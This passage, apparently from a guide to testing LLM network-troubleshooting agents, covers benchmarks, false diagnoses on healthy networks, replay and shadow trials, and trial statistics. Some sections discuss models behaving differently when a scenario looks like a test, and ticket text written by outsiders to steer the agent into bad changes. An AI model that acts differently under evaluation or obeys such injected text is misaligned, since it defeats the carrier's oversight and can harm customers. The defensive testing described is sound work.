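Most diagnosis benchmarks use only networks that contain a fault, but a live NOC also receives reports about parts of the network that are working, for instance when a customer blames the carrier for a faulty phone. *FaulT-Bench*, published in August 2026, tested agents on both kinds of report. It has 200 scenarios across eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices.

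| Ticket | Scenarios | Network | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a real fault accurately | 80 | Faulty | 0.93 |
| Blames the wrong device | 24 | Faulty | 0.96 |
| Gives the wrong cause | 24 | Faulty | 0.91 |
| Reports a fault that doesn't exist | 72 | Healthy | 0.82 |

A correct diagnosis earns 0.7 of the score and a good explanation earns the other 0.3. The developers ran each of three agents three times on every scenario, with the same 22 tools and a limit of 20 turns. The agents were a simple one built on GPT-5; Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent; and SADE, which used the same model as Claude Code but added playbooks for different families of fault.

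All three agents scored above 0.91 on accurate tickets, so these tickets can hardly separate good agents from better ones. Misleading tickets made little difference as long as something was broken, because a real fault leaves symptoms that contradict a wrong explanation. The agents did much worse on healthy networks, where SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs in which it gave an answer, the GPT-5 agent in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. In those runs, they had usually disproved the symptom in the ticket but kept looking until they found something unusual but harmless, which is common in live networks, and reported it as the cause.

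SADE's investigations of the healthy networks also received the highest marks for reasoning. A carrier that chose an agent for its thorough, well-supported reports would have picked the one with the most false diagnoses. The rates are rough, because if an agent tends to give the same answer each time it meets a scenario, there are only about 72 independent results, and SADE's 24% could be off by 10 percentage points either way.

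The wording of the ticket mattered as well. The developers rewrote each false report in five other styles without changing the network.

| Style of the false report | Average score | False diagnoses | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause (the original) | 0.82 | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 0.82 | 16% | 9% |
| Non-technical, no cause, demanding | 0.71 | 28% | 13% |
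| Non-technical, no cause, apologetic | 0.68 | 31% | 11% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 0.64 | 35% | 19% |
| The same, without addresses or device names | 0.50 | 47% | 22% |

Moving from the original to the apologetic style lowered the score by 14.5 points, and the vaguest style lowered it by 32. Confident false claims did fairly little harm because the agent could check and refute them, but vague complaints contained nothing to refute. Claude Code, the best agent on the original false reports, had the largest drop. On the vaguest tickets it gave no answer in 49% of runs and a false diagnosis in 74% of the rest, so it correctly found the network healthy in only about 13% of runs. Runs without an answer made up 9% of all runs in the study but 23% of the cost.

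The developers wrote the tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain. An LLM graded the answers. The developers rewrote only the false reports, so the results don't show whether vague wording makes agents miss real faults.

Hè and Apostolaki (2026) found a far higher rate of false diagnoses in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*. They tested newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, on 40 healthy cases in an emulated network of 1,191 devices, and the agents reported a fault in almost every one. A tool that let the agents query a logical model of the network cut the rate by a factor of two to three, which would still leave false diagnoses in roughly a third of the cases or more. Hè and Apostolaki call their results preliminary. The two studies differ in their models, instructions and networks, so nobody can tell which difference explains the gap between 11%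 and nearly 100%. A carrier can't assume that either study's rate applies to its own agent.

To test for this, the carrier should include healthy networks and score them separately. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) does something similar by checking both whether an agent finds all the real faults and whether it reports only real ones. The agent also isn't shown the list of possible fault types, because seeing it could influence the diagnosis. An instruction such as "Find the fault" implies that there is one, so the carrier should use whatever wording the agent will receive in production.

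### When most reports are false

The harm from false diagnoses depends on how many incoming reports concern real faults. Suppose a carrier receives 1,000 reports, 100 of them about real faults, and the agent finds 95 of those faults. If it also reports a fault in 11% of the 900 healthy cases, it produces 99 false diagnoses, and only 95 of its 194 reported faults (49%) are real. At a false-diagnosis rate of 24%, it produces 216 false diagnoses, and 31% of its reported faults are real. The mix of reports and the 95 detections are invented. The 11% and 24% rates come from emulated networks, and live rates could be higher or lower.

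In general, if *R* reports are real and *H* are not, and the agent finds a share *d* of the real faults and reports a false one in a share *f* of the healthy cases, then

$$\text{share of reported faults that are real} = \frac{R\,d}{R\,d + H\,f}$$

The next table keeps *d* at 95%.

| False-diagnosis rate | Share real, if 50% of reports are real | Share real, if 10% are real |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 49% |
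| 24% | 80% | 31% |
| 47% (the average on the vaguest tickets) | 67% | 18% |

An agent that looks dependable in a test with equal numbers of faulty and healthy networks can therefore be wrong about most of the faults it diagnoses in a NOC, even if its behaviour does not change. If only one in ten incoming reports reflects a real fault, the agent would need a false-diagnosis rate of about 1.2% for 90% of the faults it diagnoses to be real.

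If the cell agent had the 11% rate, received this mix of reports and changed a tilt after every diagnosis, about ten of its 20 daily changes would be to healthy cells. Most of those would do no harm, but each would use up some of the harm budget for no benefit. The agent's test suite has 300 healthy cases out of 1,400, a much smaller share than in this mix, so its overall pass rate would hide the problem. Engineers can estimate the real mix by reviewing a random sample of a few hundred past reports, and the carrier can then apply the formula to its own numbers.

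### Larger networks and incomplete data

NIKA's largest networks average about 100 nodes, while a national carrier may have tens of thousands of base stations and routers. The number of devices may matter less than the distance between a symptom and its cause. Hè and Apostolaki report that GPT-5.6 Sol, working without extra tools, had an F1 score of 0.67 for locating faults across all incidents, but 0.59 on the hardest ones, where the symptom appears far from the cause. In another of their tests, an LLM received all the relevant facts about a network and had to answer four questions in a single attempt. It correctly answered only the question about a direct connection. Working out which services a change would affect took a chain of 23 rules across 11 connections.

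Hè and Apostolaki conclude that an LLM shouldn't do this reasoning. In their system, the LLM translates the network's records into logical rules, software tests each rule against the network's behaviour, and a solver (a program that works out what the rules imply) answers the questions. On the hardest incidents, access to the solver raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0.59 to 0.82.

A carrier can measure the effect of scale by placing the same fault at increasing distances from its symptom, in networks of several sizes. If the score is still falling at the largest size the carrier can emulate, it may fall further in larger networks. In that case, the carrier could give the agent a smaller problem. The cell agent has an advantage here because a tilt change mostly affects nearby cells, but it still has to pick the right cells out of thousands.

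An emulator also answers most queries immediately and with current data. On a live network, measurements can arrive late, go missing or contradict each other, and a software update can change the format of log messages. Suppose the cell agent tilts an antenna at 2:00 and checks the dropped calls at 2:05, but the latest counters cover the period before the change. The agent may conclude that the tilt had no effect and propose another. If a tool fills in missing data with zeros, a cell that has stopped reporting looks like one with no dropped calls.

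The suite's paired cases with correct and incorrect evidence can also cover delayed and contradictory measurements, as Bilal and colleagues recommend. A careful agent should escalate more often when the data gets worse. If an agent instead acts on its own more often, the evaluation is usually too forgiving, according to Bilal and colleagues.

### Equipment and connections missing from the copy

Emulators often run open-source routing software instead of the vendors' own. *FaulT-Bench* had to translate designs for Cisco equipment to build five of its networks, and it warns that vendors' commands and access rules have no exact equivalents in the open-source software. These differences can be important, because earlier research on large networks, cited by Hè and Apostolaki, attributes over 30% of production failures to vendor-specific features. Some faults are hard to emulate even with the vendor's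 own software. The NIKA paper, *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, acknowledges that emulation can't faithfully reproduce faults that appear only at high speeds or need special hardware.

A carrier can test features that the emulator lacks by running its suite on a few real devices in a laboratory. It should report the results by vendor and not permit the agent to act on untested combinations. For the cell agent, the test should cover the counters as well as the commands, since two vendors may define a dropped call differently.

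Hidden dependencies are harder to test because an emulated network has only the connections its builders knew about. An emulator without customers would not have produced the rush of reconnecting phones that prolonged AT&T's outage unless someone had thought to simulate it.

An agent can also find the source of a fault without working out how the fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyses 5,000 agent investigations of faults in microservices, the small programs that together make up a larger online service. Agents that named the correct source had often failed to reconstruct how the fault spread, especially the links from one service to the next. This may not matter much for a read-only agent, but an agent that makes repairs needs those links to predict what else a repair will affect. A carrier should therefore score whether the agent traces the fault's spread correctly, as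 well as whether it names the right source.

The carrier can also test the emulated copy by replaying 50 past changes by engineers in it and comparing the results with what happened on the live network. If the copy fails to reproduce the side effects of five of them, an agent's clean record in the copy is weak evidence that it can make those kinds of changes safely. The carrier needs to repeat the comparison because a busy network changes constantly. Hè and Apostolaki warn that a model of such a network can be out of date within hours, and that an outdated model can be worse than none because it may be used to certify something that is no longer true.

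### Other people's changes and slow effects

In a typical benchmark, the network changes only when the agent or the test program changes it. On a live network, engineers, suppliers and other automated systems also make changes while the agent is working. Bilal and colleagues list side effects of other configuration changes as a common cause of network failures. Suppose the cell agent reads a neighbouring cell's settings at 2:00, an engineer lowers that cell's power at 2:04, and the agent tilts its own antenna down at 2:06. Either change alone would have been safe, but together they leave a street without coverage.

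There is little published evidence on how well agents handle settings that change between their last query and their command, but this is easy to test. A script can make a conflicting change in between, and the carrier can count how often the agent checks again before acting. A gate is more reliable protection because it works even when the agent never checks. It can refuse any command if the relevant settings have changed since the agent read them.

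Offline tests are also short. A run in *FaulT-Bench* takes about six minutes on average, but an antenna tilt that works well on a Tuesday night may overload a neighbouring cell during Saturday's football match. A radio simulator can run faster than real time, so the carrier can simulate the following week after the agent finishes, then score the network again. The carrier's own history can help check the simulator. Bilal and colleagues describe research that uses causal models to estimate how changes to power and handover settings affected cellular service afterwards. Such estimates would show whether the simulator predicts slow effects correctly.

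### Tests that a model has seen or might recognise

Holding out whole scenarios can still leave overlap between development and test cases, because similar incidents recur. Bilal and colleagues therefore recommend splitting by date, removing duplicates and reporting any overlap that remains. Hè and Apostolaki used a stricter split, by fault type and network region, so that no type or region used to build their tool appeared in the test.

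Suppose 70% of the test cases repeat earlier incidents, and the agent solves 95% of those but only 60% of the new ones. Its overall score is about 85%, which may be a fair forecast if live incidents repeat at the same rate. But the carrier wants an agent mainly for unfamiliar problems, so the 60% is more relevant. The carrier should report the two scores separately.

The model's training is harder to control, because the carrier usually doesn't know what was in it. *FaulT-Bench* takes five of its networks from public practice laboratories, and its developers have released the scenarios and the logs of every run so that others can check the work. Future models may train on this material. A carrier can test for memorisation by comparing an agent's scores on the carrier's incidents from before and after the model's training cutoff. A sharp drop suggests memorisation, although the later incidents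 might be harder.

A model might also behave differently because a scenario looks like a test. An emulated network tends to have few devices, neat names and no background noise from thousands of unrelated alarms. If training has made a model more cautious in such settings, its offline safety score will be too high. The score could also be too low, because practice exercises nearly always contain a fault, and a model trained on many of them may report more false faults in a laboratory than on a live network. Little or no public evidence shows how large either effect is for network agents.

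A carrier can look for such effects by running the same incident in two versions, one with ordinary laboratory names and one with production-style names, alarms and tickets. A difference larger than the usual variation between runs would mean that these surface details affect the agent's behaviour. Finding no difference is less conclusive, because the production-style version may still look like a test. Shadow mode, in which the agent works on live data but its proposals aren't executed, removes most of the signs of a test.

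### Text that outsiders can influence

The agent's inputs in a benchmark usually come from its developers. In production, tickets include customers' complaints, and logs can contain text from outside the carrier. Bilal and colleagues treat all such text, along with manuals and handover notes, as untrusted, because it may be stale, incomplete or deliberately misleading. Someone with no access to the carrier's tools may still be able to write text that influences how the agent uses them.

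A low average failure rate offers little protection against deliberate interference. If one misleading ticket in 1,000 leads the agent to make a bad change, honest customers will rarely write that ticket, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

Bilal and colleagues propose two rules for tickets and notes. Under the first, an agent may use them as leads but must confirm them with independent evidence before it proposes a change. Under the second, they must never authorise a privileged action by themselves. The carrier can test the first rule with more paired cases, in which one ticket is accurate and the other contains a false claim or a request beyond the permission. The agent's actions should be equally safe in both. The gate can enforce the second rule, provided it ignores anything written in a ticket about the permission. Specialists should run the more hostile tests on an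 isolated network.

### What emulation can still show

Emulation is still useful despite these gaps, though the main benchmarks' developers don't claim that it replaces live evidence. Zhou and colleagues state that success in an emulator doesn't directly imply readiness for deployment, because of noisy data, missing instruments, gradual change, mixed tools and hidden dependencies. They argue that emulators still preserve the main structure of an operator's work, without the risk to customers. In an emulator, the agent's commands run and change the network's state, feedback can take time, and a bad command can break something else.

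*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* also argues that production networks are unsuitable for controlled experiments for reasons of safety, privacy and repeatability. It argues that many faults remain worth studying when traffic and link speeds are scaled down, as long as causes still lead to the same effects. This argument is reasonable for a routing mistake, which blocks the same traffic at any speed, but weaker for overloads, where the amount of traffic is the problem.

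Emulation is also the only acceptable way to test some dangerous conditions. A carrier can't cut off three neighbouring cells during a flood to see what its agent does, and it might wait years for the situation to arise naturally. In an emulated network, the carrier can run 100 variations of it.

As with question sets, failures are usually more informative than successes, because an agent that breaks a small, tidy network with accurate data is unlikely to do better on a large, messy one. False diagnoses may be a partial exception, if the agent makes more of them because the setting looks like an exercise.

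How closely offline scores track live ones is unknown. A limited search found no study that measured the same agent both in an offline benchmark and on a live network, and *Beyond Fault Localization* leaves production incidents to future work. In the nearest available comparison, the offline score is unexpectedly the lower one. NIKA's developers quote 95.5% accuracy across 357 incidents for BiAn, a system that helps Alibaba Cloud's engineers find faulty devices, while GPT-5 located only 68.7% of the faults in NIKA's emulated tests. BiAn is a specialised system that was working on its owner's network, and its test data isn't public, so the figures don't show that live work is easier, only that a general-purpose agent's low score on a public benchmark is a poor predictor of how a specialised agent will perform.

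A carrier can make the missing comparison itself when it moves its agent to live data. Before the trial, it should use the offline results to write down the rates of correct, false and abandoned diagnoses it expects for each action class. Any large difference between the expected and live rates then shows where its offline suite needs work.

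## Testing on live data before the agent may act

A carrier can test an agent on its own network data for months without letting it change anything. In a replay, the agent works through past incidents and receives only the data that was available at each moment. In shadow mode, it receives live data while engineers run the network as usual, and software records its proposals without executing them. Replay is faster, because a team can run a year of incidents in a few days and repeat them with every new version of the agent, but shadow mode is less likely to leak the outcome to the agent, because nobody yet knows how the incident will end.

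### Replaying past incidents

Suppose the carrier wants to replay the cell agent's kind of work from the first half of the year. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the incidents by a fixed rule, such as every dropped-call ticket from January to June. People who choose by hand tend to prefer incidents with a clear ending.
2. Start the clock when the first engineer received the alarm.
3. Restore the settings, manuals and tickets as they stood at that moment.
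4. Freeze the agent, including its model, instructions, tools and search index.
5. Let the agent investigate. Each query returns only records that had arrived by the simulated time.
6. Stop at the first action by an engineer that changed the network, because all later data describes a network that the engineer had altered.
7. Save the agent's proposal, and only then open the record of what the engineers did and what followed.

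The fifth step depends on when data arrived, which can be much later than the event it describes. ByteDance runs a chatbot called NetAssistant that tells staff whether the network is causing their problem. *NetAssistant* (Wang, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an incident in which a switch failed at about 2 a.m., but the alert that it was unreachable came two hours late because the monitoring software tested only a management port that was still working. A replay that sorted alerts by the time of the failure would give the agent this alert two hours before it actually arrived.

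Tickets leak answers differently, because engineers edit them. A ticket first titled "dropped calls, north side" may now be titled "water in cable", and someone may have set its category when closing it. The carrier should rebuild the first version from the edit history or, if there is none, use only the original alarm. As in the offline suite, it also has to hide later tickets that mention the incident. To check for remaining leaks, the team can give the agent the ticket text without measurements. If the agent names the right cause far more often than an engineer could from the same text, the text probably still contains the answer.

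A carrier can replay past incidents to test an agent only if it saved the data the agent needs. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Alibaba Cloud, whose developers wanted BiAn, their system for finding faulty devices, to use the network's layout and the order of events. The older logs had not kept this information, so the team had to wait to collect new incidents. A carrier that expects to test an agent next year should therefore extend its retention periods now.

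The start time also affects any comparison of speed. In one replayed incident, BiAn identified the faulty router in 28 seconds, while the operators had originally taken 22 minutes. However, the operators' time started at the first alert, and new alerts kept arriving for about six minutes. Their total also included confirming the fault and isolating the router. They had identified the right router after about 19 minutes, which is still much slower than BiAn, but a fair test would start timing both at the same point in the incident and release the alerts at their original pace.

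For each run, the log should contain every query and reply with its simulated time, the exact command proposed, the stated confidence, the reasons, and any query that failed because the data wasn't saved. If the agent often asks for missing data, the replay is a poor test of it. The log should also record the version of every frozen part. A supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name, so the carrier should ask for a dated version and rerun a few fixed cases every day to detect changes.

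### Running in shadow mode

For a live trial, the cell agent gets credentials that can only read. The carrier replaces its tool for changing tilt with a recorder, which accepts the command, stores it and replies that nothing was applied. From then on, each case runs as follows:

1. The same alarm starts the agent and alerts the engineer.
2. The agent investigates and submits a proposal, or declines to make one. Software stamps the result with the time and stores it where the engineers on duty can't see it.
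3. The engineers act as they normally would and record what they did and why, including any decision to do nothing.
4. Software compares the two by a rule set in advance. For the cell agent, a match might be the same cell and direction, to within half a degree of tilt.
5. Over the following days, the software adds the service measurements and any later tickets for the cell and its neighbours.

An agent in a live trial can't see later tickets, but it can see the engineers' work on the same incident. In another of ByteDance's incidents, NetAssistant found that the network team was already investigating and passed on the team's first conclusion, which blamed a recent configuration change. That was useful to the person asking, but a trial would have wrongly counted it as agreement between two independent diagnoses. The conclusion was also incorrect, as the cause was an older error on another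 device.

The agent should therefore have no access to notes, messages or change records that engineers create for the incident after the alarm, but it will still see their changes in the network. If an engineer tilts the antenna after four minutes and the agent proposes a fix after six, the agent may have read the new setting. The carrier should count such late proposals separately, since an agent that is usually slower than the engineers has little to offer anyway.

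Hiding the agent's proposals from engineers is just as important, because engineers who have seen a suggestion may follow it and raise the agreement rate. The trial needs an exception for danger. If the agent reports that a town can't make emergency calls and nobody is responding, a supervisor outside the trial should be able to pass on the warning and mark the case as no longer blind.

Freezing the agent's version is harder over weeks than over days, since suppliers and developers want to improve it. BiAn's deployment always used Alibaba's latest Qwen model, and Wang and colleagues update its instructions every few months, so its live results come from a series of versions. A carrier can avoid mixing results by running the new version beside the old one on the same live data and keeping a separate record for each, starting from zero. This is safe because neither version can act.

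The live log must include everything in the replay log, plus the engineers' actions, the gate's decision on each proposal, and every delay or failed query. Delays matter during an outage, and BiAn's calls to its model took about five seconds on average but sometimes as long as 16.

Shadow mode tests only the agent's first action. In normal use, the cell agent would change an antenna's tilt, read the new counters and decide whether to continue, but in shadow mode the tilt never changes. The trial therefore can't show whether the agent notices its own mistakes, or what happens to a district after the agent makes 20 changes in a day.

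### The outcome nobody observed

For incident *i*, let $e_i$ be the engineers' action, $a_i$ the agent's proposal, and $Y_i(x)$ the outcome for customers if somebody carries out action *x*. The carrier wants to know

$$Y_i(a_i) - Y_i(e_i)$$

but it observes only the second term. Recorded incidents have the same limit, and shadow mode doesn't remove it, because the engineers still carry out only one of the two actions.

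When the proposal matches the engineers' action, the difference is zero. The agent did no worse than the engineers, but both may have been wrong, as NetAssistant and the network team were. An agent that learned from old tickets is especially likely to repeat the engineers' habits, including the bad ones. Good service after the change doesn't prove the action was right either, because the problem may have ended by itself.

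Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes from past cases in which engineers took the action the agent now proposes. If engineers chose that action in one in 20 similar situations, each of those cases counts 20 times, to stand in for the other 19. A few unusual cases can then dominate the estimate, and if engineers never chose the action, no estimate is possible. The method also fails if engineers acted on something they didn't record. Suppose they tilted an antenna only on nights when they knew a concert was about to end. Calls would have recovered after the concert anyway, so the estimate would overstate the tilt's effect.

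### Reviewers, verifiers and digital twins

Since the outcome is missing, the carrier has to judge the agent's proposal by other means. **Blind expert review** is closest to an engineer's ordinary judgement. Two reviewers who didn't work on the incident each look at the data available at the time and two proposed actions in random order, without knowing which came from the agent. Working separately, they decide whether either action is wrong and which is better, or that the evidence doesn't settle it. A third reviewer resolves disagreements. The carrier should first put both proposals into the same short form, because the agent's fluent prose would reveal which one it wrote. Reviewers also shouldn't know how the incident ended, since a reasonable decision can look foolish afterwards.

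Reviewers can recognise a proposal that conflicts with local knowledge, such as a landlord's rule that allows access only on weekdays. They can't observe how radio signals would have behaved, and they may share the engineers' mistaken beliefs. The carrier can measure some of the resulting errors by mixing in cases with known answers. If reviewers miss three of 20 proposals known to be harmful, the carrier should assume they miss a similar share of the harmful proposals among the other cases.

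**A configuration verifier** such as Batfish reads the routers' configuration files, works out which routes the routers would choose, and calculates where traffic would go. It can do this for both the current and proposed configurations, then list the differences. Unlike a test message, it can cover every possible destination in the model, including those nobody thought to try. It also takes little enough computation to run on every proposal.

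Like any gate, a verifier checks only the properties someone has specified. *MeshAgent*, a method for managing networks with LLMs, extracts such properties from sample requests and uses them to guide and check the model's output. This saves experts' time, but the checks could miss properties that don't appear in the samples. The verifier also assumes that routers follow their specifications, so it won't predict a software bug or an overloaded processor. Batfish is almost irrelevant to the cell agent, because an antenna's tilt doesn't change routes.

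Even when a verdict is correct, the scoring should count what a repair breaks as well as what it fixes. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* scores both. Across 231 scenarios, GPT-5.2 had the best fix score, 57.8, but its success rate was only 25.5%. GPT-5.1 fixed less than Gemini 3 Flash (45.4 against 55.4) but also did less damage, with a regression score of 5.3 against 11.3. A carrier that compared those two only on fixes would prefer Gemini 3 Flash, which might be the wrong choice. Bilal and colleagues add that evidence for a verifier can justify using it as a gate even if it doesn't show that any LLM agent has worked successfully with that gate.

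**A digital twin** is a model of a particular network, kept up to date with live data. Unlike a verifier, it may include traffic and radio signals, so it can estimate both whether a change would break a rule and how well the change would work. *Multi-Agent AI and Network Knowledge Graphs for Change Management and Network Testing* (Mabadeje, 2025), a talk about work at Cisco, describes agents that take a change request and test a proposed firewall configuration in a twin before anyone approves it for production.

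The carrier can run both actions in the twin and use the engineers' action, whose real outcome is known, to check the twin's accuracy. Suppose the twin predicts that the engineers' tilt change will reduce dropped calls to 1.2%, and the actual figure is 1.5%. If the twin predicts 1.1% for the agent's proposal, the apparent advantage of 0.1 points is smaller than the twin's error of 0.3 points, so the case is undecided. If the twin instead predicts 6%, the proposal is probably bad. The carrier most needs help judging proposals that engineers would never try, but twins are least reliable for these because nobody has been able to compare the predictions with real outcomes.

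The carrier can combine the three by running the automatic checks on every proposal and sending reviewers only the disagreements, flagged cases and a sample of the rest. It should treat the checks as separate evidence only if they use separate data.

### Scoring 1,000 proposals

Suppose, using invented figures, that the cell agent makes 1,000 proposals in shadow mode, which takes 50 days at its usual pace. The software finds that 820 match what the engineers did and 180 don't. Reviewers judge 70 of the 180 to be sound and 80 to be worse than the engineers' action, which the carrier counts as wrong. They can't decide about the other 30. They also examine a random sample of the matches and find 5% of them wrong, which suggests about 41 wrong proposals among the 820.

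| Group | Proposals | Wrong, at least | Wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the engineers | 820 | 41 | 41 |
| Differ, and worse | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Differ, undecidable | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Differ, but sound | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 121 | 151 |

Between 12.1% and 15.1% of the proposals are therefore wrong. A carrier that counted every disagreement as an error would have reported 18%, and one that counted every match as correct would have reported 8% to 11%. Leaving out the 30 undecidable cases would be misleading, because they are probably harder than average.

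The range accounts only for uncertainty from the undecidable cases, and sampling the matches adds more. If reviewers examined 200 matches and found ten wrong, the true share of wrong matches could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, which widens the overall range to about 9.6% to 17.6%. Reviewing more matches would narrow the range but take more time. The 180 disagreements and 200 matches already take 190 hours if two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every case.

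The 41 wrong matches are also the engineers' mistakes, so the same review can also be used for the human baseline. The table omits cases where engineers made a change and the agent proposed nothing. The carrier has to count those separately, or an agent could improve its score by proposing only the easy changes.

Harmful proposals are a subset of the wrong ones and need their own count. Tilting an antenna when the real problem is a damaged cable is wrong, but it may do customers no harm. Suppose two of the 1,000 proposals would have been harmful. If the gate stops 90% of harmful proposals, the carrier's budget allows one in 730, or about 1.4 in 1,000. Two is a little over that limit, but such a small count could easily have been zero or five by chance. The required length of the trial therefore depends much more on these rare cases than on the 12%.

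A sample of 200 matches is also a poor way to find harmful proposals, because it leaves the other 620 matches unexamined. The carrier should run the radio model and the rule checks on all 1,000 proposals and send every flagged one to the reviewers, whether or not it matched.

### What three cloud operators found

The best-known production studies come from companies that run data centres and the networks between them. Unlike mobile carriers' networks, these have no radio cells or emergency callers. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* notes that the companies evaluated their systems in closed settings without public data, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

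BiAn only gives advice. Alibaba's monitoring software first selects about six suspicious devices. LLMs then summarise the alerts from 11 monitoring tools, look for seven kinds of abnormal behaviour in each device, and rank the devices by how likely each is to be the source of the problem. If the ranking is unclear, BiAn adds the network's layout and the order of events, repeats the ranking three times and averages the ranks. Operators read the ranking and its explanation, then decide what to do.

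The 95.5% accuracy that NIKA's developers quote for BiAn is an average over ten runs on 357 past incidents from 17 months. Wang and colleagues counted only BiAn's first choice and compared it with the faulty device that operators later confirmed in a review. Hot Device, an existing tool that picks the device with the most alerts, was 86.3% accurate, which shows how much of the task needs no LLM. BiAn also chose from only six candidates, which included the faulty device over 98% of the time, so its task was much easier than searching a whole network, as the agents in NIKA had to do. When four other models replaced the main one in turn, accuracy was between 93.2% and 95.7%, so much of the result probably comes from the software around the model.

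Operators at Alibaba handle about 202 incidents in a typical week, or roughly 15,000 in 17 months, so the 357 cases are about 2% of the total. The developers chose non-trivial incidents with a confirmed answer, which makes them harder than average but also more clear-cut. BiAn assumes that a single device is at fault and doesn't yet handle faults in the links between devices. Its accuracy was below 90% on high-risk incidents, where a wrong answer does the most harm. If it automatically isolated its first choice and were 95.5% accurate across all incidents, it would isolate the wrong device about nine times a week. Wang and colleagues consider most such mistakes tolerable, but the decision to let an agent act depends on the mistakes that are not tolerable.

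In one of the paper's smaller experiments, the developers measured whether BiAn's instructions improved when an LLM added lessons from past incidents. They divided the incidents into five parts and tested on each part using lessons from the other four. Accuracy on the unseen part rose from 81.7% to 85.9%. But the lessons used for an early incident can come from later ones, which would be impossible in live use. Learning only from earlier incidents would be a stricter test.

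The live trial lasted ten months and measured people's speed with and without BiAn. While the operators on duty investigated as usual, two others shadowed them on the same incidents, one using BiAn and the other using a tool that suggests only the general type of cause. BiAn cut the time to find the cause by 20.5% on average, and by 55.2% for high-risk incidents. The developers matched the operators' experience as closely as they could and had them take turns, but they acknowledge that individual differences may have affected the results. A carrier could copy this design to decide whether an advisory agent is worth having. The design wouldn't show how the agent performs alone, because the operators could correct it.

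NetAssistant also mostly advises. Its LLM matches the user's question to one of more than 100 types of request, and a fixed procedure written by network engineers then does the diagnosis. A procedure can include an action, such as pausing a service on a switch to see whether it caused an overload. Wang and colleagues at ByteDance judged the LLMs of 2023 too weak at diagnostic logic to do the diagnosis themselves.

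From March to August 2023, NetAssistant's monthly false-positive rate was between 8.45% and 12.33%. This appears to be the share of reported faults that weren't real, since the developers checked the cases in which NetAssistant had diagnosed a network fault. It can't be compared directly with the false-diagnosis rates in *FaulT-Bench*, which are the shares of healthy networks wrongly diagnosed as faulty. The share of missed faults was between zero and 1.25%, but this is probably too low because it comes from reviews of incidents that users had noticed, and a fault counted as found if NetAssistant had detected it or could have detected it.

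ByteDance also reports that NetAssistant removed 50% to 90% of daily requests for an engineer's help. It counts a request as avoided when a user consults the chatbot and then doesn't contact an engineer, so the count would include a user who was wrongly told that the network was healthy and believed it.

Meta's Confucius has a wider role. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a framework on which Meta's teams build network management applications, with links to the company's existing validation tools and its own regression tests. It had been running for two years and had more than 60 applications. The paper's abstract gives no figures for accuracy or harm, and it doesn't specify which applications apply changes and which only advise. Two years of use suggests that engineers find the system helpful, but without a count of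 its mistakes, a carrier can't use that record to decide what an agent may do.

The results for BiAn and NetAssistant support letting similar systems read data and make suggestions on similar networks. They are weaker evidence for a carrier, partly because the mix of incidents differs. Alibaba's automation repairs about 92% of anomalies before an operator or BiAn gets involved. *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), an internet draft, describes automation in typical operators' networks as mostly reactive and based on fixed policies. A carrier with less automatic repair would give its agent more of the easy faults, which could raise the agent's score even if it were no better at the hard ones.

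## How many clean trials are enough

In the invented shadow trial, two of the cell agent's 1,000 proposals were harmful. That is slightly over the agent's limit, but the excess could easily be due to chance. Even if none had been harmful, 1,000 proposals would have been too few to show that the agent was within its limit.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose every trial has the same chance *p* of harm and no trial affects another. The chance that *n* trials are all clean is then $(1-p)^n$. If some value of *p* would make such a clean run very unlikely, the carrier can rule that value out. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the highest rate that the carrier can't rule out is given by

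$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean trials, for example, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 1 in 100. The 95% means that an agent with a harm rate exactly at the limit would get through all the trials without harm only one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the tested agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

The interval that Zhou and colleagues use to compare agents doesn't work when a trial has no failures. The estimated failure rate and the interval's width are then both zero, as if the trial had proved that the agent never fails.

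The carrier tolerates one harmful action in 7,300. Showing that the agent meets this limit takes about 21,900 clean actions, or three years at 20 a day. The agent would have to act on the production network for those three years, before there was enough evidence to justify letting it. Using shadow mode and the gate together can avoid this. If the gate stops 90% of harmful proposals, the agent meets the limit as long as fewer than 1 in 730 of its proposals are harmful. Showing that takes about 2,190 clean proposals, or about 110 days in shadow mode.

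This assumes that every "clean" verdict is right. If the reviewers and automatic checks miss 15% of harmful proposals, the carrier needs about 2,580 proposals judged clean.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trial. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment where it runs. If only 40 of the 2,190 proposals came during storms, the upper limit for storms is about 7%, and a trial from April to July provides no evidence about how the agent performs in snow. The carrier can extend the trial to cover those conditions or leave them out of the agent's permission.

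### When some proposals are harmful

The same reasoning works when the trial isn't clean. With *k* harmful proposals, the upper limit is the rate at which a result of *k* or fewer would have a 5% chance. For a limit of 1 in 730, it gives these totals:

| Harmful proposals | Proposals needed in total | Days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,190 | 110 |
| 1 | 3,460 | 173 |
| 2 | 4,600 | 230 |
| 3 | 5,660 | 283 |

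The cell agent made two harmful proposals in its first 1,000, so it would need about 3,600 more with no harmful ones. If its true rate is 1 in 500, it will probably make about seven harmful proposals among those 3,600.

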